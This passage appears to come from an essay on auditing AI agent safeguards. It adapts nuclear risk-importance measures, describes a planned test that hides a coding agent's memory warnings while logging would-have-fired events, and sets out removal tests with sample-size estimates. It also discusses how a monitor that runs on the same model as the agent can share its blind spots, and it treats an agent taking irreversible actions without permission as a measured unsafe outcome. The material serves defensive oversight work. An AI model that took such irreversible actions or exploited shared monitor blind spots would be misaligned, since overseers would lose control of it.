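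The rule sorts parts into four classes, depending on whether they are officially labeled "safety-related" and whether they perform a safety-significant function. A part without the label can therefore still be safety-significant. The same is true in software. The safety of a whole system may depend on version control if it lets people undo an agent's mistakes, even though developers may not think of it as a safeguard.

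Operators must classify whole systems rather than selected parts, consider failures with a common cause, and have a panel of experts decide the classification. They must review the results at least once every two refuelling outages. They can drop some special requirements for parts of low significance, but must still inspect and test any of these parts that are labelled safety-related.

A draft guideline by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an industry body, lists a part as a candidate for the significant class if its Fussell–Vesely importance exceeds 0.005, its risk achievement worth exceeds 2, or the risk achievement worth of a common failure that includes it exceeds 20. In the guideline's example, the risk achievement worth is 1.7 for a single valve, below the threshold of 2, but 54 for the failure of all three similar valves together. An analyst who removed only one valve at a time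 would have concluded from this measure that none of them mattered, although the Fussell–Vesely test also flagged the valve.

Under the guideline, the analyst first calculates a part's importance and checks whether different assumptions would change the result. If the part has low significance, the analyst can then cite a low frequency of need as one possible reason, but that frequency doesn't determine the ranking.

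Such rankings have limits even for nuclear plants. The committee that advises the US regulator on reactor safety warned in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) that parts may look unimportant individually even when they are important as a group. It also said that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and that an incomplete model of the plant distorts the rankings.

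The last problem is much worse for AI systems. Nobody has a comparable model of how failures combine in a language model or a team of agents, so auditors have to remove components and measure what happens. But they can list the parts that several safeguards share. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes recording the models, training data, tools, filters and hosting an AI system depends on, because two systems that share these can fail together. For example, if an agent and its monitor run on the same language model, the monitor may overlook the same things as the agent.

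### Safeguards that seldom act

If a safeguard is removed for two weeks and no accidents follow, it may be useless, or there may have been nothing for it to prevent. *Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) presents a plan for distinguishing these possibilities in a memory system for a coding agent, Claude Code, on one project with about 633,000 lines of code. Among other things, the memory system warns when the agent or its user is about to build something that already exists. Before the project had these warnings, a proposal to build the same existing subsystem came up in three sessions in a row.

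The warnings are rare. During ten days of detailed logging, the system processed 68 prompts, 14 of which showed an intention to build, investigate or decide something. It inserted information from memory three times in real use. Two of those insertions responded to automatic messages that nobody would act on, and Helwig has since excluded such messages.

In the planned test, the system will hide its warnings for 14 days and log a "would-have-fired" row each time it would have shown one. Helwig and the agent will then judge separately whether the work that followed duplicated something the warning would have named. The results count in favour of the warnings if there are at least two cases of duplication, and fewer in the previous 14 days at a comparable volume of work. They count against the warnings if there are no cases despite at least five would-have-fired rows. Any other result is inconclusive.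 Helwig registered these rules publicly before the test.

The would-have-fired rows record how many times the safeguard could have made a difference. Without them, the log would look the same whether the agent avoided five duplications by itself or never came close to one. Helwig likewise says that "a quiet fortnight proves nothing" in a second planned test, which switches off the memory system's health checks, because faults there are so rare.

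Even with this log, the test may not settle the question. At a rate of three firings in ten days, we would expect about four in 14 days, with a roughly 40 percent chance of reaching five. If only the one firing in response to a human prompt counts, that chance falls to between 1 and 2 percent. The ten days were unusually quiet, with about a sixth of the normal daily activity, so a busier two weeks could easily produce five. But five missing warnings without an incident would still be weak evidence. If each had a 30 percent chance of leading to duplicated work, there would be a 17 percent chance that none of the five did.

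The same kind of log would help with safety filters, approval steps and monitors that rarely intervene. Switching off a safeguard is much riskier than switching off a reminder about existing code, so auditors should test this in a sandbox where the agent's payments, emails and deletions have no real effect. They can also create situations likely to trigger the safeguard instead of waiting for them to occur.

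### An audit procedure and its costs

An auditor can use counts to measure exposure and removal tests to measure dependence. For an agent with 40 tools, the auditor starts by listing every tool and safeguard, including those with no recorded calls, along with the types of action each allows. The auditor checks the usage log for how often each action occurs, then notes the worst thing each action could plausibly do and whether anyone could undo it. This gives a rough idea of the consequences before any tests.

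Next, the auditor reads a sample of calls for each tool, with extra calls for the tools that could do the most damage. At 59 calls per tool and two minutes per call, this takes about 79 hours. The auditor should spend some of the budget on calls chosen completely at random, because their guesses about the consequences may be wrong.

To measure dependence, the auditor removes one component at a time and runs the agent on test tasks. The auditor should measure safety, such as the share of runs in which the agent takes an irreversible action without permission. They should also measure task success, because removing a component can reduce harm just by leaving the agent unable to do anything. A component is worth watching if removing it makes the agent safer, as removing a payment tool might, or more dangerous, as removing a monitor might.

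The number of runs an audit needs depends on how often the unsafe outcome occurs in the tests. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent at the 5 percent significance level, the auditor needs about 2,300 runs with the component and 2,300 without it. Testing 40 tools against a shared baseline would take about 94,000 runs. If the auditor chooses tasks that put the safeguards under pressure, so that the rise is from 20 to 40 percent, about 80 runs per version are enough, or 3,280 in all. These harder tasks show whether a component matters when it is needed, but the auditor has to estimate from the logs how often it is needed. With 40 comparisons, about two would look significant by chance, so the auditor should repeat any test that finds an effect.

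Testing components one at a time can miss those that substitute for each other, like the three valves in the nuclear example. Testing all 780 pairs of tools would take another 62,400 runs, at 80 runs per pair. The auditor can avoid most of these runs by testing only groups of components that could do the same job or fail for the same reason, such as two reviewers that run on the same model. Fifteen such groups would take 1,200 runs.

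A large MoE model has too many experts for this approach, so the auditor would have to shortlist them by output size and first-token use as well as selection counts. No published test shows how many safety-relevant experts this shortlist would miss.

The results also go out of date when the developer changes the model, the prompts or the tools, so the auditor has to repeat at least the tests that the change could affect. For a closed system, an outside auditor can read the logs and send test tasks but usually can't remove components, so the developer would have to run the removal tests, preferably on tasks the auditor chooses and with unsafe outcomes defined in advance.
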